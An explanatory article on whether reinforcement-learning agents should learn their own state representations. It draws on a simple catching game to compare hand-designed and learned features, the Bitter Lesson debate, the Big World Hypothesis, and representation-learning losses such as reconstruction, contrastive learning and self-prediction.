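# Whether agents should learn their own state representation

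## What is a state representation, and what does it mean to learn one?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts in an environment, such as a program playing a video game, a robot sorting parts, or a controller steering a car. To act sensibly, it needs an internal description of its situation, called a state representation. Sensors rarely provide this description directly. A camera above a robot arm produces an image of many thousands of numbers, while the arm's job may depend only on an object's position in space, which three numbers can describe. For a long time, engineers decided which quantities mattered and wrote code to compute them. *State Representation Learning for Control* (Lesort, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2018) describes deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, as a general way to learn state representations from data instead.

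### The reinforcement learning loop

Most of the evidence on whether agents should learn their own state representation comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, which is whatever its sensors deliver at that moment, and picks an action. The environment then changes and returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions.

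Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, so the agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of all rewards still to come:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, normally a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that comes three steps after the next reward counts as $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. A value function gives the return the agent can expect from each situation under a given policy. An agent with an accurate value function doesn't need to search far ahead, because it can take the action that leads to the most valuable next situation.

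A small catching game illustrates all of this. Researchers use versions of it as a basic test, and *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes one on a ten-by-five grid. The version here uses a five-by-five board. A ball starts in the top row and falls straight down, one row per step. A paddle in the bottom row moves one column left, one column right, or stays. The usual reward, also used in *Towards model-free RL algorithms that scale well with unstructured data* (2023), is zero until the ball reaches the bottom row. The game then ends with a reward of +1 if the paddle is in the ball's column and −1 if it is not. The ball can be in 25 places and the paddle in 5, which makes 125 situations.

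Let $h$ be the ball's height in rows above the bottom and $d$ the number of columns the ball is to the right of the paddle, negative if it is to the left. The paddle has $h$ moves remaining and needs $|d|$ of them to reach the ball. Ignoring discounting, the best possible value of a situation is therefore +1 when $|d| \le h$ and −1 otherwise. Moving towards the ball, or staying if it is directly overhead, is always among the best actions.

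### Observation and state

The state is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next. Its defining feature is the Markov property, which means that if you know the present state and the action, also knowing the past does not improve any prediction. In the catching game, a picture of the whole board has this property, so the observation can serve as the state.

It stops doing so after a small change in the rules. Suppose that a coin toss at the start of each game sets a wind that pushes the ball one column left or right at every step. When the ball is one row up, directly above the paddle and away from the walls, the paddle should move, but a single picture doesn't show which way. Two successive pictures are enough to tell. Real sensors often have the same limitation. A single video frame does not show how fast a car is moving, and a robot's camera cannot see behind a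 box. Researchers call this partial observability.

The remedy is to build the state from the past. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) puts it formally: the environment's own state is generally hidden from the agent, which may therefore construct a state of its own,

$$s_t^{\alpha} = f(h_t),$$

where $h_t$ here stands for the history of observations, actions and rewards up to step $t$. The function $f$ can be very simple. Agents that play Atari games often stack the last few frames into one input, a trick known as frame stacking, and recurrent neural networks carry a running summary forward from step to step. In theory there is an ideal choice, the belief state, which lists the probability of every possible hidden situation given the history. In the windy game it starts at one half for each wind direction and jumps to certainty after the ball's first move. For problems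 of realistic size, though, the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls computing the belief state and the best policy from it "wildly intractable", so working agents make do with approximations.

How much an agent loses by ignoring the past depends on the task. To measure this loss, *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) proposes comparing agents that have more information about the state with agents that have less, keeping everything else roughly equal. A large gap in performance means memory can help. The straight-falling game would show no gap, since one picture contains everything the agent needs, while the windy game would show a clear gap.

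The literature uses the word "state" loosely. Lesort and colleagues, like many robotics papers, use it for the compact description that the agent learns. It helps to distinguish the state from its representation, because an agent can have a poor representation of a well-defined state, and much of the research tries to determine how poor that representation is.

### Features written by hand

The oldest way to represent a state is as a list of features. A feature is one number or yes/no entry, such as the ball's height. The simplest value function built on such a list is linear, a weighted sum:

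$$\hat{v}(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_n\phi_n(s)$$

The features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$ are fixed in advance, and learning adjusts only the weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$. The textbook section *Reinforcement Learning with Features* notes that this form often works well but requires more knowledge of the domain than methods that treat every state separately.

In the catching game, a designer who knows the rules might give the agent only the height and the offset. The height takes 5 values and the offset 9 (from −4 to 4), so the 125 situations reduce to 45 combinations. With one yes/no feature for each combination, the agent has 45 weights to learn, and what it learns in one situation applies to every other situation with the same height and offset. For example, whatever it learns with the ball directly overhead at a given height applies in all five columns.

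The form of the features matters as much as their content. Suppose the designer gives the agent the same two quantities as plain numbers, so that the estimate is a constant plus $w_1 h + w_2 d$. A ball three columns to the left is as hard to reach as one three columns to the right, so the two must have equal value, which forces $w_2 = 0$. The estimate then does not depend on the offset, even though the agent has it, because a weighted sum cannot use it in this form. At the other extreme, the designer could write a single feature that equals 1 when $|d| \le h$ and 0 otherwise. The value is then −1 plus twice that feature, and the agent has almost nothing left to learn because the designer has already solved the game. Most hand design falls between these extremes.

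Lesort and colleagues list four criteria from earlier work for a good representation. It should contain what the agent needs to choose an action, let the agent estimate values accurately, carry over to new situations with similar futures, and have few dimensions. They note that many representations can meet all four for the same problem. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes the last criterion as a balance between too much information, which slows learning, and too little, which keeps the agent from ever reaching the best policy.

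Height and offset do well by these standards, but they leave something out. When the ball is two columns to the left of the paddle, moving right does nothing if the paddle is already in the rightmost column, but moves the paddle if it is one column further in. The two situations share a height and an offset, so the representation cannot predict the result of that action. This does not matter for catching, since moving right is never the best action in either situation. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar point precise for models, the learned simulations that some agents use for planning. It counts two models as equivalent if both produce the same updates to value estimates for a chosen set of policies and functions. As that set grows, fewer models qualify, until only an exact model of the environment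 remains. Something similar should hold for representations, which can leave out less when the agent has to do more with them.

### Features that the agent learns

To learn a representation is to replace the fixed features with adjustable ones. The value function keeps its shape:

$$\hat{v}(o) = w_1\phi_1(o;\theta) + w_2\phi_2(o;\theta) + \dots + w_n\phi_n(o;\theta)$$

Now a neural network called the encoder computes the features $\phi_i$ from the observation $o$, or from several recent ones. Its weights, $\theta$, may number in the millions. Training changes both $\theta$ and $w$, so the features change while the agent learns. In many systems, another network replaces the weighted sum, or the encoder feeds a policy directly, but the encoder still computes the features and the rest of the system still uses them.

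*Combined Reinforcement Learning via Abstract Representations* (2018) used a catching game of this kind, played from screen images in which the balls are blocks of dark pixels. The images don't label which block is the ball and which is the paddle, so an encoder has to learn to detect both, and the distance between them, through training alone. The features it learns may not resemble a designer's. For example, one unit might respond to a mixture of height and offset that a designer would not think to use.

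The practical difference shows up when the rules change. Suppose the columns are numbered 1 to 5 from the left, and the ball now drifts one column to the right at each step while it is in column 1 or 2, but falls straight down in the others. If the ball is one row up and directly above the paddle in column 4, the paddle should stay. If the same happens in column 2, the paddle should move right, because the ball will land in column 3. Both situations have height 1 and offset 0, so an agent that sees only those two features must treat them alike. More training can't help, because the agent never sees which column the ball is in.

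A designer who learns of the new rule can fix this by replacing the offset from the ball with the offset from the column where the ball will land. The new features are just as compact, but someone has to notice the failure, understand its cause and make the change. An encoder that receives the whole board still has that column in its input, so further training can in principle bring it into the representation. Experiments are needed to show how reliably this happens in practice.

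### From designed to learned

*S-RL Toolbox* (2018), a set of environments and measures for research on state representation learning, notes that an agent's state is usually either a short list of quantities supplied by a human expert or the raw observation, and treats learned low-dimensional states as a third option. In practice, these options form a range, and many systems combine them.

At the designed end, people write every feature and the agent learns only how to use them. A designer can instead build in less knowledge through the architecture, the pattern of connections in the network. The standard example is the convolutional network, which slides one small detector across the whole image. On the catching board, a three-by-three detector needs nine weights and works in every position, while a unit wired to all 25 cells needs 25 weights and must learn about each cell separately. The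 convolutional design assumes that a ball looks the same wherever it appears. This is a weaker assumption than the offset feature's, because the detector's output still records where it found the ball, so later layers can treat the left half of the board differently.

Structure of this sort can greatly reduce how much an agent has to learn. *Towards model-free RL algorithms that scale well with unstructured data* builds a larger task out of many independent catching boards. Ten five-by-five boards, with 125 situations each, would have $125^{10}$ joint situations, roughly a billion trillion, but an agent can learn to play them all by learning to catch on each one. A representation that keeps the boards separate needs only 1,250 entries.

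A pre-trained encoder is further along the range. It is trained beforehand, perhaps on a large collection of images or on recordings of other agents, and the new agent learns its behaviour using the encoder's features. People choose the data that shapes these features but don't write the features themselves. In joint training, the encoder and the behaviour learn at the same time from the same stream of experience. Echchahed and Castro separate this question of timing from whether the objective that trains the policy or value function also adjusts the encoder's weights. An encoder can learn alongside the behaviour but from a different objective, such as predicting the next observation.

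At the far end is learning from scratch, where the encoder starts from random weights and trains only on the agent's own experience. Even then, a person has chosen the architecture, the inputs and the reward. In the windy version of the game, the network can learn which way the ball is going only if it is given two frames instead of one. The reward matters just as much, because it determines what the representation has to be good for. Under the original rules, an encoder that learns only from catches and misses gets no training signal to preserve the ball's column once it has the offset, so it may discard the column, which the designer of the 45 combinations also left out.

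## Why let the agent learn its own representation?

Learning does not guarantee a better representation, because an encoder can discard the ball's column just as a designer can leave it out. Researchers who favour learning mostly base their case on what happens later, when the agent faces tasks nobody planned for or has much more computing power.

### Tasks that nobody specified in advance

*Representation Change for Learning* (2010), a short statement of aims from the University of Alberta's reinforcement learning group, gives the simplest argument. The group observes that researchers know the choice of features affects learning but usually leave that choice to the person who builds the agent. It argues that this is not enough for an agent that operates for a long time and must solve many related tasks not fully specified before deployment, and that such an agent should construct better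 features from its own experience.

The argument assumes that different tasks need different features and that the designer can't foresee the later tasks. An unstated assumption is that the designer can't update the agent later. This is the argument's weakest point, because engineers update deployed software all the time. The argument is strongest for agents that meet new tasks faster than people can respond, or that fail in ways people can't diagnose. If the tasks are related, a designer can also supply some of the features in advance. For example, if all of a robot's tasks involve moving objects, the designer can supply object positions, which will be useful in most of the tasks, and let the agent learn the rest.

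The group was considering three ways to build features. The agent could generate features at random and see which perform well, add features that respond when its predictions go badly wrong, or look for structure in its experience that lets it generalise in new ways. All of this has to run as fast as the agent acts. The group also suggests that when data is plentiful, adding features may be more powerful than compressing the input into a few features. This is in tension with the common view that a good representation has few dimensions.

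### Distinctions that the features erase

As the drifting ball showed, more practice cannot make up for a missing feature. In general, for any two situations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and any policy $\pi$ that sees only the features:

$$\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(\phi(s_1)) = \pi(\phi(s_2))$$

The ceiling argument is that if a fixed representation makes two situations look the same to the agent, but they call for different actions, the agent will sometimes get at least one of them wrong, however long it trains.

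A new rule in the catching game shows how low the ceiling can be. Half the balls are now red, and the agent scores −1 for catching a red ball and +1 for missing it. An agent that sees only height and offset can't tell the colours apart, so it catches both kinds with the same probability $p$. Its average score is $2p - 1$ on ordinary balls and $1 - 2p$ on red ones, and over all games

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(2p - 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 2p) = 0.$$

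The result is zero for every value of $p$, so nothing the agent learns can help. An agent that sees the colour can score +1 in every game, because the paddle always has time to reach or avoid the ball.

David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, make a similar argument about rewards in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that an agent usually meets an "impenetrable ceiling" when human experts judge its actions without measuring the consequences, because it can't discover strategies that the experts fail to appreciate. Their claim isn't about features, but hand-designed features limit an agent in much the same way, because it can't make improvements that depend on information its designers left out.

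One objection to this argument is that every useful representation discards some information, often harmlessly. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives an example in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). Telephone engineers in the twentieth century worked out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs, so that they could fit more calls on one wire. Speech recognition systems still process sound with techniques from that work before any learning begins. Brooks points out that the compressed signal must still contain everything needed to understand speech, because people can understand it. So hand-designed features limit an agent only when they merge situations that need different actions, and the argument for learned representations includes no estimate of how often designers make that mistake.

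Learned representations have limits too. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) prove in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* that an agent that is part of its environment has finite capacity, so there are some behaviours it can never produce. An encoder trained under the old catching rules may also ignore colour, though further training can recover colour from colour images, just as it can recover the ball's column.

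### A world larger than the agent

Khurram Javed and Sutton's Big World Hypothesis (2024) goes further than the Alberta argument, which is about what the designer doesn't know. The hypothesis, as quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment." This argument would apply even to a designer who knew everything, because the agent has no room for a complete description.

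In a 2026 Sequoia podcast interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton argued that the world must be far more complex than any one agent because it contains many other agents. Every agent therefore has to approximate the world. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in, so the agent should revise it as it moves. Javed added that two equally large systems could never fully model each other.

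Revising its features helps an agent only when it can relearn them before the world changes again. Suppose an agent has room for the features of only one game and plays ten different games in turn, for $N$ rounds each. It starts with the right features for the first game. If it never changes them, it has to guess in the other nine. If it instead replaces its features after each switch, and guesses only during the $K$ rounds this takes, it plays well for $9(N - K)$ more rounds than the fixed agent.

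Lewandowski and colleagues tried to prove the hypothesis mathematically. Their agent maximises a quantity they call interactivity, which is high when its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. In the version they can compute, interactivity is how much lower the agent's prediction errors are than those of a copy that stops learning. They prove that an agent with this goal has limited capacity and does worse if it stops learning. But the goal rewards continued learning, so the theorem does not show that an agent with an ordinary goal, such as catching balls, must keep learning. In a test where the agent observes only its own actions, deep linear networks sustained interactivity but standard deep nonlinear networks did not. So an agent may need to keep learning but be unable to, a problem studied in a separate literature.

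Existing tests don't settle the matter. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) criticises standard benchmarks for continual learning because their data changes abruptly, for example when all the pixels in an image are suddenly shuffled, while real data tends to change gradually. The benchmarks also don't put a small agent in a much larger world, where more capacity would always bring a substantial improvement.

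The strongest opposing idea is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), which holds that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* treats the two hypotheses as competing predictions. If the Platonic one is right, an agent trained across enough simulated worlds should work in the real one without further learning.

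Evidence from 2026 partly supports this view. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which learned simulations, or world models, started from different pre-trained vision systems and were all trained to predict what happens next. The models showed signs of convergence, though their architecture limited it. How much convergence researchers find also depends on how they measure it. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) compares several versions of the claim. One version applies only to local neighbourhoods, because after calibration larger models still agree more about which items are close together, while most of the growth in overall similarity disappears.

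Even if models converged strongly, part of the big world argument would still hold, because models can represent the same things and still leave out most of the world. Simulators have a similar problem. When one of the podcast's hosts pointed out that some self-driving companies train mainly in simulators, Javed replied that engineers have to keep fixing those simulators when they don't match real roads. Javed would rather have the agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience.

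### The Bitter Lesson

The most influential argument for learning is historical. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from the falling cost of computation. Researchers who treat computing power as fixed can improve their systems only by adding human knowledge, which works in the short term. Over a somewhat longer period, much more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it, chiefly search and learning, overtake methods built on human knowledge.

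Sutton supports this with four cases. Deep search beat the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. In Go, search combined with learning from self-play did the same about twenty years later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later continued the trend. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-written detectors for edges and other image features.

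These cases are not equally relevant to representations. The chess result is evidence for search, and Sutton notes that learning played no big role in that program. Speech and vision are more relevant because learned descriptions replaced hand-written ones in those fields. Also, four cases that Sutton chose can show only a tendency, and that tendency depends on computation continuing to get cheaper.

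Brooks replied six days later in *A Better Lesson* that people still do design work, but in other parts of the system. For example, they build an assumption into convolutional networks that would take many orders of magnitude more training to learn from data. They also choose the network and the training regime, and label millions of images. Brooks described a network that read a stop sign with tape on it as a speed limit sign, a mistake people avoid because they know stop signs are red. He argued that collecting enough labelled images to teach a network this builds in knowledge as much as writing a colour-processing stage does. He also doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper at the old rate, and proposed counting the total cost of a solution, including human ingenuity and energy.

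In 2025 Brooks conceded that removing hand-built models of phonemes, edges and shading had been critical to the success of learning in speech and vision. But he maintained that engineers still choose where learning begins. Speech systems typically cut sound into short frames, perhaps 25 milliseconds long, and split each frame into frequency bands before the network receives it.

The two agree on many of the facts but disagree about whether the remaining design is small or a large part of the work that Sutton doesn't count. Sutton's rule is to build in methods for discovering structure and leave out the structure that people have already discovered. Convolution is an awkward case for this rule because it builds in an assumption about space and symmetries. Sutton lists both among the things that researchers should not build in, but he accepts that modern vision systems use convolution.

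In the Sequoia interview, Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning need not conflict in principle, but in practice people who are fond of existing knowledge tend to dismiss learning. He now regards large language models as examples both for and against the essay, because they improved enormously by using more computation but depend on human text, which is finite.

### What evolution builds in

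Animals seem to be a counterexample to learning everything from experience. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning, and that animals learn quickly because their brain wiring is highly structured at birth. The genome is too small to list every connection, so it must contain a compressed description, which Zador calls the "genomic bottleneck". Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, use artificial networks to study how a small genome could specify such complex circuits. Their examples of innate ability include spiders that build webs and monkeys that fear snakes soon after birth.

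The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has used a similar argument against Sutton. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thezvi summarises Karpathy's view that animals depend on an "evolutionary outer loop", a long optimisation process that precedes any individual's learning. In remarks that Simon Willison quotes, Karpathy also says that developers are not running this process, because they train language models to imitate human writing.

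These are good reasons not to start every agent from random weights, but weaker reasons to design its representation by hand. Evolution found the animal's features by trial and error over a very long time. In AI, an encoder that one agent learned and another inherits is a closer equivalent than a hand-designed one. Sutton accepts this kind of inheritance, and expects that developers will copy experienced robots and let the copies continue learning.

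### OaK and the plan to learn everything at runtime

Silver and Sutton predicted in a 2025 essay that agents will soon learn mainly from their own experience. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems. It began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written, and its learning algorithm then generated a hundred million more. AlphaProof supports the case for learning from experience, but it also started from human knowledge. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build a system that starts without it. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, its investors Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that will discover all its knowledge through its own experience, with no pre-training.

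Sutton's own proposal is OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. Sutton presented OaK in 2025 and again in a lecture at MIT in May 2026, where, as The Tech (2026) reported, the argument was that agents must find abstractions while they run because the world is too complex for people to engineer them in advance. According to the MIT CSAIL summary, every component keeps learning, each weight has its own learning rate, which the agent also learns, and the agent builds abstractions in five steps. In the catching game, they might go like this:

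1. The agent creates a new feature, such as "the ball is directly overhead".
2. It sets itself the subproblem of making that feature true.
3. It learns a way of moving the paddle that solves the subproblem. This is an option.
4. It learns a model that predicts where the ball and paddle will be when the option ends.
5. It plans with that model, treating "get under the ball" as a single step.

Each feature can thus give the agent a new skill and a new prediction, so creating features matters much more than it does in an agent that only uses them to estimate values. Creating good ones is hard because the number of possible features is enormous and most are useless. In the Sequoia interview, Sutton proposes that the agent keep adding units with random weights and use ordinary training to test whether they are any good, which resembles the first method on the Alberta group's 2010 list. Sutton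 and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to develop the approach, and Javed expects results to get worse before they get better. One person who attended the 2025 talk, galtay, found the ideas exciting but thought Sutton had not fully worked them out. OaK is still a research plan, with no experimental evidence that learned features beat designed ones.

### Performance, cost and change

The arguments are about different things, so one experiment can't test them all. The ceiling argument and the Bitter Lesson concern final performance, meaning how well an agent does once it has had as much experience and computation as it can use. Testing them means training until scores stop rising, then repeating the comparison with larger networks and more computation. Sutton predicts that hand-designed features will win after a short training run, so that result isn't evidence against him. His argument would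 be weakened if the learned representation stayed behind however much computation it got.

Brooks's objection is mainly about the resources each approach uses, which scores alone don't measure. A fair comparison has to include the engineers' time, data, computation and energy for both approaches, including the work of choosing an architecture or building a simulator. An agent with learned features could get the highest score and still be a poor choice for a factory that needs one robot to do one job.

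The Alberta argument and the Big World Hypothesis are about change, so a high score on a task that never changes supports neither. A useful experiment would change the task partway through and measure how much experience each agent needs to recover. It should also include an agent with hand-designed features that its designer can rewrite, because that is the alternative engineers have to learned features.

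## How does an agent learn a representation while it learns to act?

A network learns features through many small adjustments to its weights that reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. One such loss is based on reward, and most modern agents add others that don't depend on reward. Each loss trains the network to keep some information about the agent's situation and lose the rest, so comparing losses first requires knowing what a representation must preserve.

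### What a representation has to keep

In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) sort researchers' definitions of a state representation into three levels. The least demanding level requires that any two situations the representation merges have the same optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$ for every action. This value is the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then acts as well as possible.

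A representation that captured only the value of a situation would not be enough for choosing actions. In the version of the catching game with red balls, an ordinary ball and a red ball one row above the paddle are both worth +1 to a skilled agent. But the paddle must stay for the ordinary ball and move for the red one, so the representation has to distinguish them.

The next level adds two conditions. If $z = \phi(s)$ is the representation of the present situation and $z'$ that of the next one, then

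$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid s,a] = R_z(z,a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(z' \mid s,a) = P_z(z' \mid z,a).$$

The representation must predict the reward as well as the full situation would, and it must predict its own next value equally well. Together these conditions give it the Markov property, and Ni and colleagues call such a representation self-predictive. At the most demanding level, the representation must also predict the next observation. Any representation that meets a more demanding standard also meets the less demanding ones.

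Height and offset, the two hand-written features of the catching game, fail even the least demanding test. They don't show when a wall will stop the paddle, so they can't always determine the value of moving right. An agent can play perfectly without this information, so the formal standards are stricter than good play requires. If the board's columns wrapped around, with column 5 next to column 1, height and offset would pass, and the 125 situations would reduce to 25 groups.

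These groups are an example of bisimulation. Two situations are bisimilar if every action gives the same expected reward in both and leads to each group with the same probability. An algorithm can find the groups by starting with all situations together, splitting them wherever expected rewards differ, and then repeatedly splitting any group in which the same action leads members to the current groups with different probabilities.

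Bisimulation is all or nothing, so researchers also use a distance that measures how far two situations are from being bisimilar:

$$D(s_1,s_2) = \max_a \Big[\, |R(s_1,a) - R(s_2,a)| + \gamma\, W_D\big(P(\cdot \mid s_1,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s_2,a)\big) \Big]$$

$W_D$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance, as measured by $D$, that probability must move between situations to turn one distribution into the other. If nothing is random, $W_D$ is the distance $D$ between the two next situations.

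Suppose an ordinary ball and a red ball are in the same position, with $\gamma = 0.9$. One row from the bottom, any action catches both balls or misses both, so the rewards differ by 2 and $D = 2$. A row higher, the next action earns no reward with either ball, so $D = 0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. In the top row, $D = 2 \times 0.9^3$, or about 1.46. Echchahed and Castro explain that this distance is useful because the optimal values of two situations never differ by more than $D$. The bound can be loose. In this example the two optimal values are equal, because a skilled agent wins with either ball.

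Value equivalence, the standard from Grimm and colleagues, can require much less of a learned model, which has to get only the agent's own value updates right. These are usually Bellman updates, which replace an estimate $v(s)$ with the expected value of $r + \gamma v(s')$ under a policy. Suppose the environment moves from situation A to B or C with equal probability, and $v$ rates B at 0, C at 1 and D at 0.5. A model that always moves from A to D is wrong about every transition, yet its update is correct, because 0.5 is the average of 0 and 1. The model fails if its updates must also be correct for a second function that rates B and C the same way but D at 2. In the catching game, three sufficiently different policies and 125 sufficiently different functions would rule out every transition model except the true one.

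### Learning from reward alone

The simplest agents train the encoder with the same loss as the behaviour. In Q-learning, a standard method, a network estimates action values and the loss is

$$L_{\text{RL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} \bar{Q}(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big)^2.$$

The target is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. A copy of the network, $\bar{Q}$, estimates that value, and the update does not change the copy.

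The smallest possible network shows how this loss reaches the encoder. It has one input $x$, one encoder weight $w$ and one output weight $u$. The feature is $h = wx$ (not the ball's height here) and the estimate is $Q = uh$. Let $x = 1$, $w = 0.5$ and $u = 1$, so $Q = 0.5$. The agent receives a reward of 1 and the game ends, so there is no later reward and the error is $\delta = 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. Each weight moves by the step size, here 0.1, times the error, times the effect of that weight on $Q$:

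$$u \leftarrow 1 + 0.1 \times \delta \times h = 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1.025$$

$$w \leftarrow 0.5 + 0.1 \times \delta \times u \times x = 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 1 \times 1 = 0.55$$

The estimate rises from 0.5 to about 0.56, and the feature itself has changed along with the weight on it.

The encoder's update is proportional to both $\delta$ and $u$, so it is zero when either is zero. If $u$ starts at 0, the first update changes only $u$, to 0.05. The next one changes $w$ by about 0.005, a tenth of the change above. A zero error is a bigger problem because it can last. In the catching game, an agent whose estimates all start at zero predicts zero for the first three moves, receives zero reward, and learns nothing from them. Only the last move produces an error. The encoder then learns about higher rows only as the value estimates spread upwards from the bottom, which takes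 much longer in a game with one reward every thousand steps.

Reward-driven training may discard details such as the ball's column, but in practice the agent can be slow to learn which details don't matter. Ni and colleagues added between 16 and 256 irrelevant random numbers to the observations of simulated walking robots. The agent that learned from reward alone did worse than one that also predicted its next observation, even though only the second agent had to model the random numbers.

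The same researchers tested agents on 20 small grid worlds, where the agent sees only part of the map and earns a reward only on success. When agents learned from reward alone, the rank of their representation, which is the number of independent directions it uses, fell during training. Reward-only agents still perform reasonably well when rewards are frequent. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) found that one such agent performed decently across robot-control tasks with distracting inputs, and noted that earlier studies often overlooked it.

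### Extra predictions and contrastive losses

An auxiliary task gives the encoder something to learn from when rewards are missing. The network makes an additional prediction from its representation, and the encoder trains on the sum

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2 + \dots$$

where each $\lambda$ sets how much a task counts. The predictions can concern the next reward, the end of the episode or the action that the agent just took. Echchahed and Castro warn that no theory guarantees that a given task will help, and that someone has to tune the weights.

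The information an auxiliary task preserves depends on what it predicts. An inverse model takes the representations of two successive observations and predicts the action taken between them. In the catching game, the paddle's position before and after the move usually reveals the action, and the ball adds nothing because the agent doesn't control it. An encoder trained only on this task could therefore leave out the ball.

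Reconstruction preserves far more. A second network, the decoder $\psi$, tries to redraw the observation from the representation, and the loss is the error in the picture:

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \lVert \psi(\phi(o)) - o \rVert^2$$

Lesort and colleagues describe an early system that compressed images of a real pole into two numbers in this way and then learned to balance it. The weakness of reconstruction is that it treats all pixels as equally important. On the five-by-five catching board, a decoder that always draws an empty board gets 23 of 25 cells right. If the background is clean, training will eventually fix the other two cells because they are the only errors left. If the background flickers, most of the error comes from the flicker, and a small encoder may use its capacity to represent that instead.

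Ni and colleagues found that predicting the next observation worked best in 20 grid worlds with clean observations and rare rewards. Predicting the next representation came second, and learning from reward alone came last. When the observations contained irrelevant numbers, the agent that predicted observations got worse much faster than the one that predicted representations.

Contrastive learning avoids redrawing anything. It takes an observation, a related one (the positive) and $N$ unrelated ones (the negatives), and trains the encoder to make the related pair more similar than the others:

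$$L_{\text{con}} = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(z,z^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(z,z^+)} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\text{sim}(z,z_i^-)}}$$

With one negative, a similarity of 2 for the related pair and 0 for the unrelated pair gives a loss of 0.13. If the encoder maps everything to the same point, all the similarities are equal and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. The negatives therefore penalise an encoder that stops distinguishing between situations.

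The choice of positives determines what the encoder discards. CURL uses two altered copies of the same image, while other methods use observations close together in time. Random cropping, a common alteration, shifts the picture slightly. An encoder that learns to ignore such shifts can keep the offset between ball and paddle while discarding the column. This is harmless in the original game but causes problems in the version where the ball drifts only in columns 1 and 2. Contrastive methods also need many negatives that are neither too easy nor too hard.

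### Predicting the next representation

Self-prediction keeps the target inside the agent. From the present representation and the action, a small network $g$ predicts the representation of the next observation:

$$L_{\text{self}} = \big\lVert g(\phi(o),a) - \text{sg}\big(\bar{\phi}(o')\big) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $\bar{\phi}$ is either the encoder itself or a slowly changing copy of it, and sg (stop-gradient) means that the update treats the target as fixed.

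Ni and colleagues prove that this loss fits well with reward-driven training. If the agent's action values are correct and it can predict its next representation, it can recover the expected reward by subtraction:

$$R_z(z,a) = Q(z,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(z',a')\Big]$$

The agent then has a self-predictive representation without ever training a separate reward predictor.

The danger is collapse. An encoder that outputs the same constant for every observation makes its next output perfectly predictable, so the loss is zero and the representation is useless. A one-weight encoder shows how training gets there, and how the stop-gradient prevents it. Let the representation be $wx$ and the prediction of the next one $p\,wx$. Suppose $x = 1$ now, and the next observation is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best predictor is $p = 0.5$. Without the stop-gradient, training can reduce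 the error by moving the target as well as the prediction. Taking half the squared error as the loss, the average gradient for $w$ is

$$w\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p - x')^2\big] = 0.25\,w,$$

so with a step size of 0.1 every update shrinks $w$ by 2.5%, all the way towards zero. With the stop-gradient, only the prediction can move, and the average gradient is

$$w\,p\,\mathbb{E}[p - x'] = w \times 0.5 \times (0.5 - 0.5) = 0.$$

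The weight keeps its size provided that $p$ is the best predictor for the current encoder, so the predictor has to learn faster than the encoder.

*Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proved the general version for linear networks. With a stop-gradient and an optimal predictor, the features can rotate during training, but their lengths and the angles between them stay the same, so features that start out different can't merge. In small randomly generated environments, the features began to merge after removing the stop-gradient or adding noise to the predictor.

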